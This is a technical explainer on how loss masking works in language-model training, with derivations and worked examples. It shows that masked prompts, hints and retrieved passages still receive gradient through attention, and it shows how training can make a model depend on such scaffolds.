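# How a Language Model Learns to Rely on Text That Is Excluded from Its Training Loss

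## What a loss mask removes and what it leaves in place

A loss mask determines, for each token, whether a language model's prediction error counts during training. Developers use one when they want a model to read part of the training text without learning to write it. The usual case is chatbot training, where each example contains a user's question and a good answer, and the developer wants the model to produce answers. The mask excludes errors on the question, but the question stays in the input and the model still uses it to predict the answer. Errors on the answer therefore also train the model to use the question. If the masked text is a hint or special instruction that will later be removed, the model may come to rely on it.

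### Next-token training

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The cross-entropy loss measures the model's error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the text continues with "all", the loss is about 0.82. It would be about 0.11 if the model had given "all" a probability of 0.9, and zero if it had given "all" a probability of 1.

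The training text supplies the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label anything. The model also makes each prediction from the true preceding text rather than from its own earlier guesses, a practice that Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. A helpful passage at the start of a training example is therefore present, complete and correct, whenever the model predicts the text that follows it, even if the passage is masked from the loss.

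The network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For each weight, the training software calculates how the total loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Backpropagation computes it by tracing each error backward through every calculation that contributed to it. The software then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over many texts.

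In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, an earlier word affects a later prediction through a mechanism called attention. Each token has its own column of computation, which turns the token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises that vector layer by layer. At each layer, attention compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each of them a weight, and copies in a blend of their content according to those weights. It never copies from later positions to earlier ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, treat a transformer layer as a "read" step, which attention performs, followed by a "compute" step, and point out that a prediction depends on past positions purely through attention.

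### The masked objective

Write the tokens of a training text as $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and the loss on token $i$ as $\ell_i$. Ordinary training minimises the plain sum of these losses. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, write the masked version with one extra factor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{T}(1-m_i)\,\ell_i(\theta),\qquad \ell_i(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

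Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_{<i}$ for everything before token $i$. A masked token has $m_i=1$, which multiplies its loss by zero, and a scored token has $m_i=0$, which leaves its loss unchanged. (Much published code uses the opposite convention, with 1 for scored tokens.) The software usually divides the sum by the number of scored tokens, which changes only the scale in what follows.

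A short chat example, adapted from one in Jurafsky and Martin, shows the effect. It opens with a system prompt, the instruction a developer places before the user's text. For simplicity, each word or punctuation mark is one token, and the example omits the markers that real chat formats put between speakers.

| Positions | Part | Tokens | $m_i$ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | System prompt | Answer / concisely / . | 1 | masked |
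| 4–10 | Question | What / is / the / capital / of / France / ? | 1 | masked |
| 11–13 | Answer | Paris / . / end-of-answer marker | 0 | scored |

Of thirteen possible loss terms, three survive: $\ell_{11}+\ell_{12}+\ell_{13}$. The first of them, written out, is

$$\ell_{11}=-\log p_\theta(\text{Paris}\mid \text{Answer concisely. What is the capital of France?})$$

The loss has no terms for predicting the ten masked tokens, but all ten still appear to the right of the bar in every remaining term. The end marker is still scored because the model learns from it when to stop, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains in a guide to prompt masking.

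The network predicts token 11, "Paris", from the vector at position 10, which belongs to the question mark, a masked token. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation describes this as a one-token shift between inputs and targets. The mask therefore removes the loss on predictions *of* masked tokens but leaves those tokens' columns active, and the last masked column before the answer directly produces the answer's first word.

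### Masking the loss, blocking attention, deleting the text

Engineers use "masking" for several operations, which differ in whether the model is still trained to predict a token and whether later tokens can still attend to it.

| Operation | Does the token's own error count? | Can later tokens read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Yes | Yes |
| Loss mask | No | Yes |
| Attention block | Yes, unless a loss mask also covers it | No |
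| Deletion | No | No |

An attention mask can stop later positions from attending to earlier ones. Trainers use one, for instance, when they pack several unrelated examples into one sequence and want to keep tokens in one example from attending to tokens in another. The mask has to cover every later position to keep the earlier information out. If position 20 cannot attend to position 5 but can attend to position 12, and position 12 can attend to position 5, then information from position 5 can still reach position 20 through position 12.

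A loss mask leaves the masked tokens readable, whereas hiding tokens from the model can make its predictions much worse. *Hide to See* (2026) trains a smaller vision-language model to imitate a larger one while hiding some of the earlier reasoning tokens from the smaller model. The method normally keeps the immediately preceding token visible. Allowing that token to be hidden too lowered the average score across seven benchmarks from 47.34 to 40.91.

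If text is deleted from the training data, the model never sees it. An intermediate option keeps each token's position but discards its identity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) calls this option removal and compares it with a loss mask on medical tokens as a way to keep medical knowledge out of a model. Removal replaces each medical token with a single placeholder and masks the loss on the placeholder too. According to the paper, the loss mask preserves coherent context for the rest of the document, but the model may develop non-trivial representations of the medical words. Removal sacrifices that coherence to keep the model from seeing the words.

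The word "masked" also has an older sense, from BERT and its relatives. Those models learn by filling in blanked-out words from the text on both sides, so their masked tokens are the ones they must predict, not the ones excluded from the loss.

### Do masked tokens "contribute nothing to the gradient"?

Masked tokens still affect the weight update, although descriptions of masked training often imply otherwise. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs in which only the response tokens "contribute to the gradient". *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), which introduced a pair of Arabic-centric language models, describes "backpropagation on the answer tokens only". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says that tool outputs and retrieved passages contribute "exactly zero". All three are right about which tokens'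 errors enter the loss sum, which is probably all they were meant to say, but they are wrong as statements about which tokens affect the update.

The documentation of PyTorch, the software library used for much of this training, can be misread in the same way. It describes an ignored target as one that "does not contribute to the input gradient". Here "input" means the input to the loss function, which is the raw scores the network outputs. An ignored position's own loss term does contribute zero gradient to those scores. The description does not apply to the input text, or to the gradients that other positions' loss terms send back through it.

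If we replace "France" with "Italy" in the example and keep "Paris" as the target, $\ell_{11}$ rises sharply because a competent model now expects "Rome". This happens even though the mask is unchanged and the ten missing terms are still missing. So the loss on a scored token depends on a masked one. It therefore also depends on the weights that turned the masked word into a vector and the weights that later positions use to read that vector, and gradient descent adjusts both. Raschka correctly notes that gradients from the response loss flow into the hidden states of the prompt tokens and the parameters that produced them. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the gradient is a sum over pairs of positions, one where the weights acted and one, the same or later, where the error arose. A loss mask removes only the pairs whose error arose at a masked token, so it keeps those where the weights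 acted on a masked token and the error arose at a scored one.

Padding that comes after the answer is one kind of masked token that has no effect on the training loss. Trainers add padding to short examples so that all the examples in a batch have equal length. No scored token comes after this padding, so no scored prediction depends on it. The usual software labels both padding and prompts −100, which may be partly why people confuse the two. But a masked prompt comes before the scored tokens, so their predictions can depend on it.

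### Where trainers use loss masks

Instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, is the most familiar setting for loss masking. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a typical early case, the loss covers the assistant's side of each conversation and multiplies every user token's term by zero. One reason to mask is that prompts can be much longer than responses. Raschka notes that with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a response of 50, about 95% of the terms in an unmasked loss would come from the prompt. Hugging Face's trainer masks the prompt by default when the data comes as prompts and completions. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) instead gives the prompt and response separate weights, with the usual mask as the special case (0, 1). It argues that ignoring the prompt entirely may leave a model worse at understanding unfamiliar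 prompts.

Masks are just as common when a model works with tools. A model with access to a search engine writes a query, receives passages, and continues writing, so the sequence alternates between its own text and retrieved text. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) gives the standard argument for masking the passages, which is that training on them would teach the model to generate external content, whereas it needs to learn when and how to search. There is some evidence that masking helps. *Search-R1* (2025) reports steadier training and better results with retrieved tokens masked. *ZeroSearch* (2025), using a three-billion-parameter Llama model, reports an average score of 36.07 over seven question-answering benchmarks with the mask and 34.53 without it. This modest gain comes from five of the benchmarks, and the scores on the other two are identical. Both comparisons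 keep the passages in the model's context and change only whether they are scored, so they don't test what the model can do without them.

Trainers can also use hints in reinforcement learning. If a problem is so hard that a model never solves it, the model gets no reward to learn from, so a trainer can add a partial solution to the prompt. The reward then makes the tokens that the model wrote more or less likely, while the loss excludes the hint.

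In pretraining, developers use the mask for a different purpose, to let a model learn *about* text they do not want it to produce. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) masked the loss on toxic sentences from Reddit but left them visible to the tokens that followed. The masked sentences could still affect training through the loss on those later tokens, so masking them was different from deleting them, and the phrase "contribute nothing" is inaccurate.

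### Two roles, a scaffold and a gap

Yuan and colleagues distinguish a token's *target role*, in which the model learns to predict it from earlier tokens, from its *context role*, in which the model learns to use it to predict later ones. Ordinary training gives a token both roles, though the token's own loss measures only the first. A loss mask removes the target role and leaves the context role. According to Wang and colleagues, training then shapes the internal representation of a masked word in a toxic passage only to the extent that this helps the model predict later low-risk tokens.

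Much of the masked text in these examples is there to help or steer the output. The word *scaffold* covers all such text, whether it is a system prompt, a hint, a tag or a retrieved passage. To find out how far a trained model relies on its scaffold, one runs the model twice, with and without it, and subtracts:

$$\text{dependence gap}=\text{performance with the scaffold}-\text{performance without it}$$

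The same subtraction works for the rate of a behaviour, such as how often the model refuses a request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trained model solves 80% of a set of problems with a hint and 50% without, a gap of 30 points. That gap alone does not show that training did any harm. A retrieved passage, for example, may contain a fact that no model could supply from memory, so a wide gap would be expected. If the model scored 60% with the hint and 50% without before training, the gap has grown by 20 points, but the model does as well on its own as it did before. If it scored 80% and 70%, the gap has grown by the same amount because the model has become worse on its own. A claim about dependence therefore needs both scores and a baseline to compare them with.

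A loss mask removes direct training to write the scaffold, because it sets the loss terms for the scaffold's own tokens to zero. Training can still change the probability of scaffold text indirectly, since all positions share the same weights and an update that trains the answer can affect them all. Training may also increase the model's reliance on the scaffold, because the gradient from every scored token can flow through attention to the scaffold positions. The objective allows this but does not guarantee it. A model could in principle learn to do the task equally well with or without the scaffold, and whether it does is partly a question for experiment.

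## How the error on a scored token reaches a masked one

With a loss mask, gradient still flows from errors on scored tokens back to the computation at masked ones. It flows through attention by two routes, which a few lines of calculus can separate.

### Which contributions the mask removes

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, which makes it hard to see where an update came from. Wu and colleagues get around this by pretending, for the length of the calculation, that each position has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$ at position $i$. Let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction that the network makes at position $j$. Attention only looks backward, so $L_j$ depends on the copies at positions 1 to $j$ and on no others. Setting all the copies equal again gives the ordinary gradient as a double sum:

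$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=\sum_{i}\;\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}L_j$$

The terms with $i=j$ train a position to make its own prediction, while those with $i<j$ train it to help with later predictions. Wu and colleagues say the latter encourage *pre-caching*, in which a model computes something at one position that is of no use there but is useful at later ones.

Their paper does not deal with loss masks, but adding one takes a single factor. Position $j$ predicts token $j+1$, so $L_j$ is the same quantity as $\ell_{j+1}$ in the masked objective, and

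$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=\sum_{j}(1-m_{j+1})\sum_{i\le j}\nabla_{\theta_i}L_j$$

A masked token's loss thus drops out together with everything it would have sent back to earlier positions.

The "Paris" example has thirteen tokens, ten of them masked. The first token has nothing before it, so the model makes only twelve predictions. Linking each position to every prediction made there or later gives 78 links.

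| Where the network used the weights | Error on a masked token (2–10) | Error on a scored token (11–13) |
|---|---|---|
| Positions 1–9 (masked) | 45 links, removed | 27 links, kept |
| Position 10 (masked) | none | 3 links, kept |
| Positions 11–12 (scored) | none | 3 links, kept |

Of the 33 surviving links, 30 lead to a masked position. This count does not measure the strength of the links, and a link carries almost nothing if the later position barely attends to the earlier one.

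Position 10 has its own row because its token is masked but its prediction, "Paris", is scored. It therefore receives every kind of gradient that an ordinary scored position receives. The same is true of the last token of a hint that comes after the question. The one-token shift has the reverse effect in a search transcript. The last token of the model's query is scored, but the prediction at its position is not, because it predicts the first token of the retrieved text, which is masked.

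At positions 1 to 9, the mask removes every term with $i=j$. In ordinary training, the network's vector for "France" is trained to help predict both the question mark that follows it and the answer further on, whereas in the masked run only the answer supplies any gradient there. Wu and colleagues contrast pre-caching with a *breadcrumbs* explanation, in which the features that best serve the immediate prediction happen to be the ones that later positions need. Pretraining may well have left such features at the prompt positions, but the immediate predictions there add no gradient during the masked run.

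### Two routes through an attention head

Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at a given position, the head compares that position's query $q$ with the key $k_t$ of each visible token $t$ and assigns the token a score $s_t=q\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the query. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_t$ that are positive and sum to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values, $o=\sum_t a_t v_t$.

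*Deep learning for pedestrians* (Boué, 2025) derives every gradient of such a head by hand. For a single reading position, let $g$ be the gradient of a scored token's loss with respect to the head's output $o$. Moving $o$ in the direction opposite to $g$ lowers the loss.

The value path follows directly from the formula for the output. Token $t$ contributes $a_t v_t$ to it, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_t}=a_t\,g$$

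All the tokens that the head reads get a push in the same direction, in proportion to the attention they received.

The score path is less direct because attention weights must sum to 1. Raising $s_t$ raises $a_t$ at the rate $a_t(1-a_t)$ and lowers every other weight $a_u$ at the rate $a_t a_u$. Each change in attention alters the loss by $g\cdot v$ for the token concerned. Adding these effects gives

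$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_t}=a_t\Big(g\cdot v_t-\sum_u a_u\,g\cdot v_u\Big)=a_t\,g\cdot(v_t-o)$$

The quantity $g\cdot v_t$ estimates how much the loss would rise if the head attended slightly more to token $t$. A negative value means the loss would fall. The sum is the average of this quantity over the tokens the head attends to. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a token's score rises when attending to it lowers the loss more than attending to the average token does.

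Boué also shows that the score gradients for one reading position sum to zero. Total attention is fixed, so a scaffold can gain attention only if other text, such as the user's question, loses some. With two visible tokens, a token whose score rises always gains attention, but with many, a token whose score rises slightly can still lose attention to one whose score rises a lot.

Neither formula contains the mask of the token being read, so token $t$ receives the same gradient from a later scored token whether or not it was itself a target. Both formulas do contain $a_t$ as a factor, so a head that gives the scaffold almost no attention sends almost no gradient back to it, while a head that already uses the scaffold sends much more.

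### One training step by hand

Suppose the answer position can attend to two tokens, one from the scaffold and one from the task. Both have an attention score of 0, so each gets half the attention. Each token's value is a single number, 1 for the scaffold token and 0 for the task token. The head's output $o$ is the logit of the correct answer, which the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-o})$ converts into a probability.

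The output logit is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5$, which gives the correct answer a probability of 0.622. For this loss, the gradient with respect to the logit is that probability minus 1, so $g=-0.378$. The gradient is negative because a larger logit would reduce the loss.

On the value path, the gradient is $0.5\times(-0.378)=-0.189$ for both tokens. A step of size 1 subtracts it, raising the scaffold's value to 1.189 and the task token's value to 0.189.

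On the score path, $g\cdot v$ is −0.378 for the scaffold and 0 for the task token, and the average is −0.189. The scaffold's score gradient is therefore $0.5\times(-0.378+0.189)=-0.094$, and the task token's is $0.5\times(0+0.189)=+0.094$. The same step moves the scores to 0.094 and −0.094, which the softmax turns into attention weights of 0.547 and 0.453.

| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
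| Attention to the scaffold | 0.50 | 0.547 |
| Value of the scaffold token | 1 | 1.189 |
| Value of the task token | 0 | 0.189 |
| Output with the scaffold | 0.50 | 0.736 |
| Output without the scaffold | 0 | 0.189 |
| Dependence gap | 0.50 | 0.547 |

Without the scaffold, the head has only the task token to read, so its output is that token's value. This output has risen from 0 to 0.189, so the model does better than before even without the scaffold. The gap has grown because the model has improved slightly more with the scaffold present.

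When the two paths are run separately, all the growth in dependence, the extra 0.047, comes from the score path. If only the values change, the output rises to 0.689 with the scaffold and 0.189 without it, so the gap stays at exactly 0.50. If only the scores change, the output rises to 0.547 with the scaffold and stays at 0 without it. The value path still reduces the error more here.

That division depends on the equal starting scores. Suppose the scaffold begins with 80% of the attention and everything else stays the same. The scaffold's value then rises by 0.248 and the task token's by only 0.062, because each is updated in proportion to its attention. The gap grows from 0.80 to 0.967, and the value path alone would have taken it to 0.949. When a head already relies heavily on the scaffold, the task token gets little of the training signal, and the value path widens the gap as well.

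A training step raises attention to the scaffold only when doing so reduces the error. If we swap the values, so that the task token has 1 and the scaffold 0, the same step cuts attention to the scaffold from 0.50 to 0.453, because attending to the scaffold now makes the prediction worse.

When the gap changes only slightly, whether it grows or shrinks can also depend on how it is measured. In the original example, the difference in the probability of the correct answer grows from 0.122 to 0.129, in line with the logits. The difference in loss shrinks from 0.219 to 0.212, because the loss curve flattens as predictions improve. The example shows that a single step of ordinary gradient descent can make a model better without its scaffold and also more dependent on the scaffold. One step on two invented tokens is not enough to establish how large the effect is in a real model, or whether it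 persists over a long run.

### Changing the reader and changing what it reads

The example adjusted values and scores directly, but training adjusts the weights that produce them. A score is the product of a query, which comes from the reading position, and a key, which comes from the masked one. Its gradient therefore splits in two:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial q}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_t \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_t}\,k_t,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial k_t}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_t}\,q$$

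The gradient on the query produces a *reading-side update*, which changes the weights at the reading position so that the query moves toward the keys of tokens that helped and away from the keys of those that did not. Reading-side updates also include changes to how the reading position processes the head's output, such as in the feed-forward computation that follows attention.

The gradients on the key and the value each produce a *masked-side update*. These updates change the key and value weights as the network applies them at the masked position. The gradient then continues down through the lower layers at that position and changes how the network builds the masked token's vector. In the double sum, these updates are the terms where $i$ is a masked position and $j$ is a later scored prediction. A scaffold token can thus become easier to find through its key and more useful to read through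 its value, even though the model has not been trained to produce it.

Stopping gradients from entering the masked positions is one possible remedy for dependence, but the later positions could still learn to query the scaffold more strongly. Wu and colleagues trained models with the cross-position terms removed, and those models still learned to read from earlier positions.

The two names describe where a contribution arises, but both contributions update the same weights. A head applies the same key matrix to both prompts and answers, so a masked-side update to that matrix will also change the keys of scored tokens and of any text the model reads after training. For the same reason, an update that comes entirely from the answer can change how the network represents a prompt.

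In a network with several layers, the error can also reach the scaffold through an intermediate token. Boué shows that when one attention layer feeds another, the final output contains products of attention weights, one from each layer. Suppose the scaffold is a single token at the start of the text. In the second layer, the answer position gives the scaffold a weight of 0.1 and a question token a weight of 0.6. In the first layer, that question token gives the scaffold a weight of 0.5. Considering attention alone, the scaffold's content reaches the answer with a weight of 0.1 directly and $0.6\times0.5=0.3$ through the question token. The gradient travels back along the same connections with the same weights, so most of it reaches the scaffold through the question token, which is itself masked. The question token's first-layer query is also trained to attend to the scaffold.

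### What gets no gradient at a masked position

Some of the computation at a masked position has no effect on any scored prediction and so gets no gradient. In each block of the network (an attention step followed by a feed-forward step), a later position uses only an earlier position's key and value, which are computed from the vector that enters the block. The rest of the computation at the earlier position goes into the vector that leaves the block, which supplies the keys and values of the next block. Because no block follows the last one, everything it computes at a masked position other than the key and value gets no gradient.

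| Computation at a masked position | In earlier blocks | In the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Key and value | gradient | gradient |
| Query, and the attention output it produces | gradient | none |
| Feed-forward computation | gradient | none |
| Output prediction | does not occur | none |

In the last block, the query, attention output and feed-forward result at position 5 are used only to predict token 6. If token 6 is masked, that prediction has no loss, so they receive no gradient. In Boué's formulas, a position's query gradient depends on the error in that position's own output, while its key and value gradients combine the errors from every position that attends to it. The key and value at position 5 can therefore still receive a gradient from later positions.

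The table does not apply to two kinds of masked position. At a position just before a scored token, such as position 10, every row has a gradient. In padding after the answer, no row does. "None" in the table means only that the masked position contributes no gradient, since the last block's query and feed-forward weights still learn from the scored positions.

Some attention heads add a constant vector, called a bias, to every key. This bias gets no gradient at any position, because it shifts all of a given reader's scores by the same amount, which does not change the softmax output. Boué proves that the gradient is exactly zero. The other gradients on the score path therefore depend on differences between tokens, and a head cannot learn along this path to read every token more.

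The embedding table, at the bottom of the network, holds one input vector for each token in the vocabulary. In Boué's derivation, the gradient for each vector is the sum of the error signals that arrive at all the positions where its token occurs. The word "concisely" in the system prompt is never a target, but the errors on "Paris" and the two tokens after it can still change the input vector for "concisely".

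A model also needs an output vector for each token, which it multiplies by the final vector at a position to get the token's logit. The logit determines how likely the model is to write that token next. If "concisely" occurs only in masked text, its output vector never gets the upward push that a correct target gets. It still gets small downward pushes, because at every scored position the cross-entropy loss lowers each wrong token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

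Many models save memory by using one table for both input and output vectors, an arrangement known as tied embeddings. In these models, an update that makes "concisely" more useful as context also changes the vector that governs how likely the model is to write it, even when the word is masked from the loss. If the update changes the shared vector by $\delta$, the word's logit at a position with final vector $h$ changes by $\delta\cdot h$, which may be positive or negative. With separate tables, the same training can affect the probability of writing the word only through the other weights.

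### How much of the signal takes the value path?

Liu, Wu and Du (2026), in *AlphaToken*, use a similar decomposition for a different purpose. They want to know which tokens in a response are worth training on, so that a trainer can mask the rest. For each response token $t$ they add a direct term, from the token's own loss, to a downstream term, from the losses on later tokens that read it:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_t^{\text{tot}}=\nabla_\theta \ell_t+\sum_{k>t}\sum_{l}\frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial h_k^{l}}\,\frac{\partial h_k^{l}}{\partial h_t^{l-1}}\,\frac{\partial h_t^{l-1}}{\partial\theta}$$

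Here $h_t^l$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$. Read from left to right, the product shows that the loss on token $k$ depends on the vector at $k$, which depends through attention on the vector at $t$ one layer below, which depends on the weights. Liu and colleagues apply this only to response tokens. For a masked prompt token, the direct term would be zero, leaving only the downstream term.

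The same distinction applies to the paper's method. It drops the tokens with the lowest total value from the loss, but dropping a token removes only its direct term.

To save computation, Liu and colleagues keep the value path in the downstream term and discard the score path. For one head, the effect of the earlier token's vector on the output at position $k$ is

$$\underbrace{a_t W_V}_{\text{value path}}+\underbrace{\frac{a_t}{\sqrt d}\,(v_t-o_k)\otimes(q_k W_K^{\top})}_{\text{score path}}$$

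where $W_V$ and $W_K$ are the value and key matrices. The factor $a_t(v_t-o_k)$ is the one in the score gradient above. They show that the size of the score part is at most $(C/\sqrt d)\,a_t\,\lVert v_t-o_k\rVert$, where $C$ is the largest query length times the size of the key matrix. They then argue that this is small at both extremes of attention. If $a_t$ is close to 0, the whole expression is close to 0. If $a_t$ is close to 1, the output is nearly identical to $v_t$ and the difference vanishes.

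The argument about strong attention is sound, and the worked example is consistent with it. The scaffold's score gradient is half the size of its value gradient when the scaffold has 50% of the attention, and one fifth when it has 80%. The argument about weak attention does not show that the value path dominates, because both gradients contain the factor $a_t$, so they shrink together and their ratio does not change. Between the extremes, where a head divides its attention among several tokens with different values, neither limit applies.

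The remaining factor, $1/\sqrt d$, makes the score part small in wide heads only if $C$ does not grow with $d$. Liu and colleagues note that $C$ is finite for any well-defined transformer, but it could still grow with $d$. Boué gives the usual reason for dividing scores by $\sqrt d$, which assumes that query and key entries typically have a size of about 1. A query with $d$ such entries has a length of about $\sqrt d$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt d$ in the bound. The value path may well be larger in practice, but that depends on how long the queries are in a trained model.

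The derivation also counts only a single hop from one position to another. Liu and colleagues say longer routes fade because each extra hop adds another factor of $1/\sqrt d$, but their claim is about the score part. A relay along value paths has no such factor, and the question-token example shows that it can carry more than the direct route.

As a check, they plotted attention weights against the distance between $v_t$ and $o_k$, scaled by $\sqrt d$, for pairs of tokens during training. Most pairs had a small attention weight, a small distance or both. One factor in the bound is therefore usually small, but the plot doesn't measure how much of the gradient takes each path. Many of those pairs have a small attention weight, which makes the value path weak too. The pairs also come from the layers and window that the method scores, by default the last three layers and tokens at most 32 positions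 apart. A system prompt is often much further than that from the answer it affects.

Even if the value path carries most of the gradient, it is not necessarily the path that creates dependence. In the example with equal attention, the value path had twice the gradient but added nothing to the gap. Discarding the score path may be a reasonable shortcut for ranking response tokens but still leave out the part that matters most when a model begins to favour a scaffold.

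There is better evidence that the downstream term as a whole carries useful information. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Google's four-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-4B on programming tasks, keeping half of the response tokens in the loss. They scored each version by averaging its result on a coding benchmark with its results on general benchmarks. Choosing tokens by both terms gave 56.21, by the direct term alone 54.72, and by the downstream term alone 52.94. Choosing at random scored 7.40 points below the full method, or about 48.8. Ranking tokens by the errors on later tokens alone therefore worked better than choosing at random. None of the versions included the score path, so we can't tell from this comparison what was lost by discarding it.

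## Why training can make a scaffold needed as well as useful

A single training step shows which way the weights begin to move, but whether a model ends up relying on its scaffold depends on the weights it has when training stops. The objective only partly determines those final weights. They also depend on the starting weights and on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

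### What the objective determines

Write $x$ for the task, $s$ for the scaffold and $y$ for the answer. Averaged over the training data, the masked objective is the expected value of $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x,s)$. It reaches its minimum when the model's probabilities match how often each answer follows each combination of task and scaffold. A model that ignored the scaffold could at best match how often each answer follows the task alone. The difference between the two minimum losses is the conditional mutual information:

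$$I(y;s\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x,s)}{p(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This quantity is positive whenever the scaffold contains information about the answer that the task does not. Suppose every question has two equally common answers and a hint tells the model which one is correct. The lowest possible loss is 0.693 without the hint and 0 with it. Unless it memorises the training examples, a model can get below 0.693 only by using the hint, even though the hint is masked.

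*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a gap of this kind. It trained models on text from artificial grammars, some with metadata in front of the text and some without. The models trained with metadata reached a much lower loss when they had it at test time. When they didn't have it, their loss did not differ significantly from that of the models trained without it, so the whole gap came from doing better with the metadata.

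This can happen even when the scaffold's words are meaningless. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's web domain in front of it and masked the domain from the loss. The average benchmark score stayed at 56.7 when they replaced each domain with a random string, using the same string for every page from that site. The model could still use the strings to identify documents from the same site.

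By contrast, a fixed system prompt, such as "Answer concisely." at the start of every training example, carries no information in this sense because it never varies. The best model that uses it has the same loss as the best model that ignores it. But the objective covers only the model's behaviour with the prompt present. Two models could give identical answers with the prompt, but when it is removed, one could keep giving those answers while the other returns to its earlier behaviour. Both have the same loss on every training example, so the data do not determine which model training will produce.

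### An example with two weights

A model with two weights, $b$ and $w$, is enough to show how gradient descent chooses:

$$\text{output}=b+w\,s$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the scaffold's feature inside the model, which is zero when the scaffold is absent. The weight $b$ represents learning that works with or without the scaffold, and $w$ represents learning that works only through it. The desired output is 4 in every example, and the loss is half the squared error. If $e$ is the output minus 4, the gradient of the loss is $e$ for $b$ and $e\,s$ for $w$.

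If both weights start at zero and $s=1$ in every example, the two gradients are always equal, so the weights rise together and stop at $b=w=2$, where the training error is zero. Without the scaffold, the output drops from 4 to 2. The solution $b=4$, $w=0$ fits the training data equally well and needs no scaffold, but gradient descent never reaches it because every example changes both weights by the same amount.

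If the scaffold's feature is three times as strong, the gradient on $w$ is three times the gradient on $b$. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves $b$ to 0.4 and $w$ to 1.2. The output is then $0.4+3\times1.2=4$, so training stops, and removing the scaffold reduces the output from 4 to 0.4. In general, a scaffold feature of strength $s$ contributes a share $s^2/(1+s^2)$ of the output. Strength is squared because a stronger feature gets a larger weight and also multiplies that weight by a larger number.

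Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show more generally, in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, that when a linear model has many perfect solutions under a loss like this one, gradient descent that reaches zero error finds the solution closest to its starting weights. Every gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in directions those inputs span. In the example, the only such direction is $(1, s)$. Step size and mini-batches do not change which solution gradient descent reaches, and neither does momentum if the weights start at zero.

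The same arithmetic describes animal conditioning. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) sets out the Rescorla–Wagner model, in which the strength of each cue changes by a learning rate times the cue's intensity times the prediction error. Two cues that always appear together share the learning, so an animal responds less to either one alone than if that cue had been paired with the reward by itself, an effect called overshadowing. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that finds fallen fruit by a tree's strong odour and so learns little about the tree's distinctive shape. In a season when the tree has no odour, the squirrel doesn't recognise it as a source of food.

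### What the example leaves out

Language models train on cross-entropy, which has no finite minimum here, so the weights keep growing. If the output is the logit of the right answer in a two-way choice, the gradients keep the ratio of 1 to $s$ and the scaffold's share is unchanged. But removing a scaffold that carries half of what a model learned can do little visible damage to accuracy. A logit of 8 gives the right answer a probability of 0.9997. With $s=1$, removing the scaffold reduces the logit to 4, which still gives 0.98. With $s=3$, only 0.8 is left, and the probability drops to 0.69.

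How much a model relies on the scaffold also depends on the optimiser. Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In the example with $s=3$, this division cancels the advantage of $w$, and the weights rise together to $b=w=1$. Removing the scaffold then leaves 1 instead of 0.4. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that, in two-layer networks trained on the same data, gradient descent produced a simple linear rule and Adam produced a richer one. It also found that Adam made models more robust to spurious features.

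The structure of the network can have the opposite effect. In a transformer, learned quantities multiply one another, as when an attention weight multiplies a value. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) studies a linear model in which every coefficient is a product of two trainable numbers. Each product grows in proportion to its current size, so early differences between coefficients widen, and gradient descent starting near zero tends to reach a solution with few nonzero coefficients. If the same thing happened in the example, nearly all the learning would go to the scaffold.

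| Training rule, with $s=3$ | $b$ | $w$ | Output without the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Adam from zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent on products, from near zero | about 0 | about 1.33 | about 0 |

All three rules fit the training data perfectly. A real transformer is trained with Adam and involves many multiplications, so the example doesn't show which tendency would be stronger in one.

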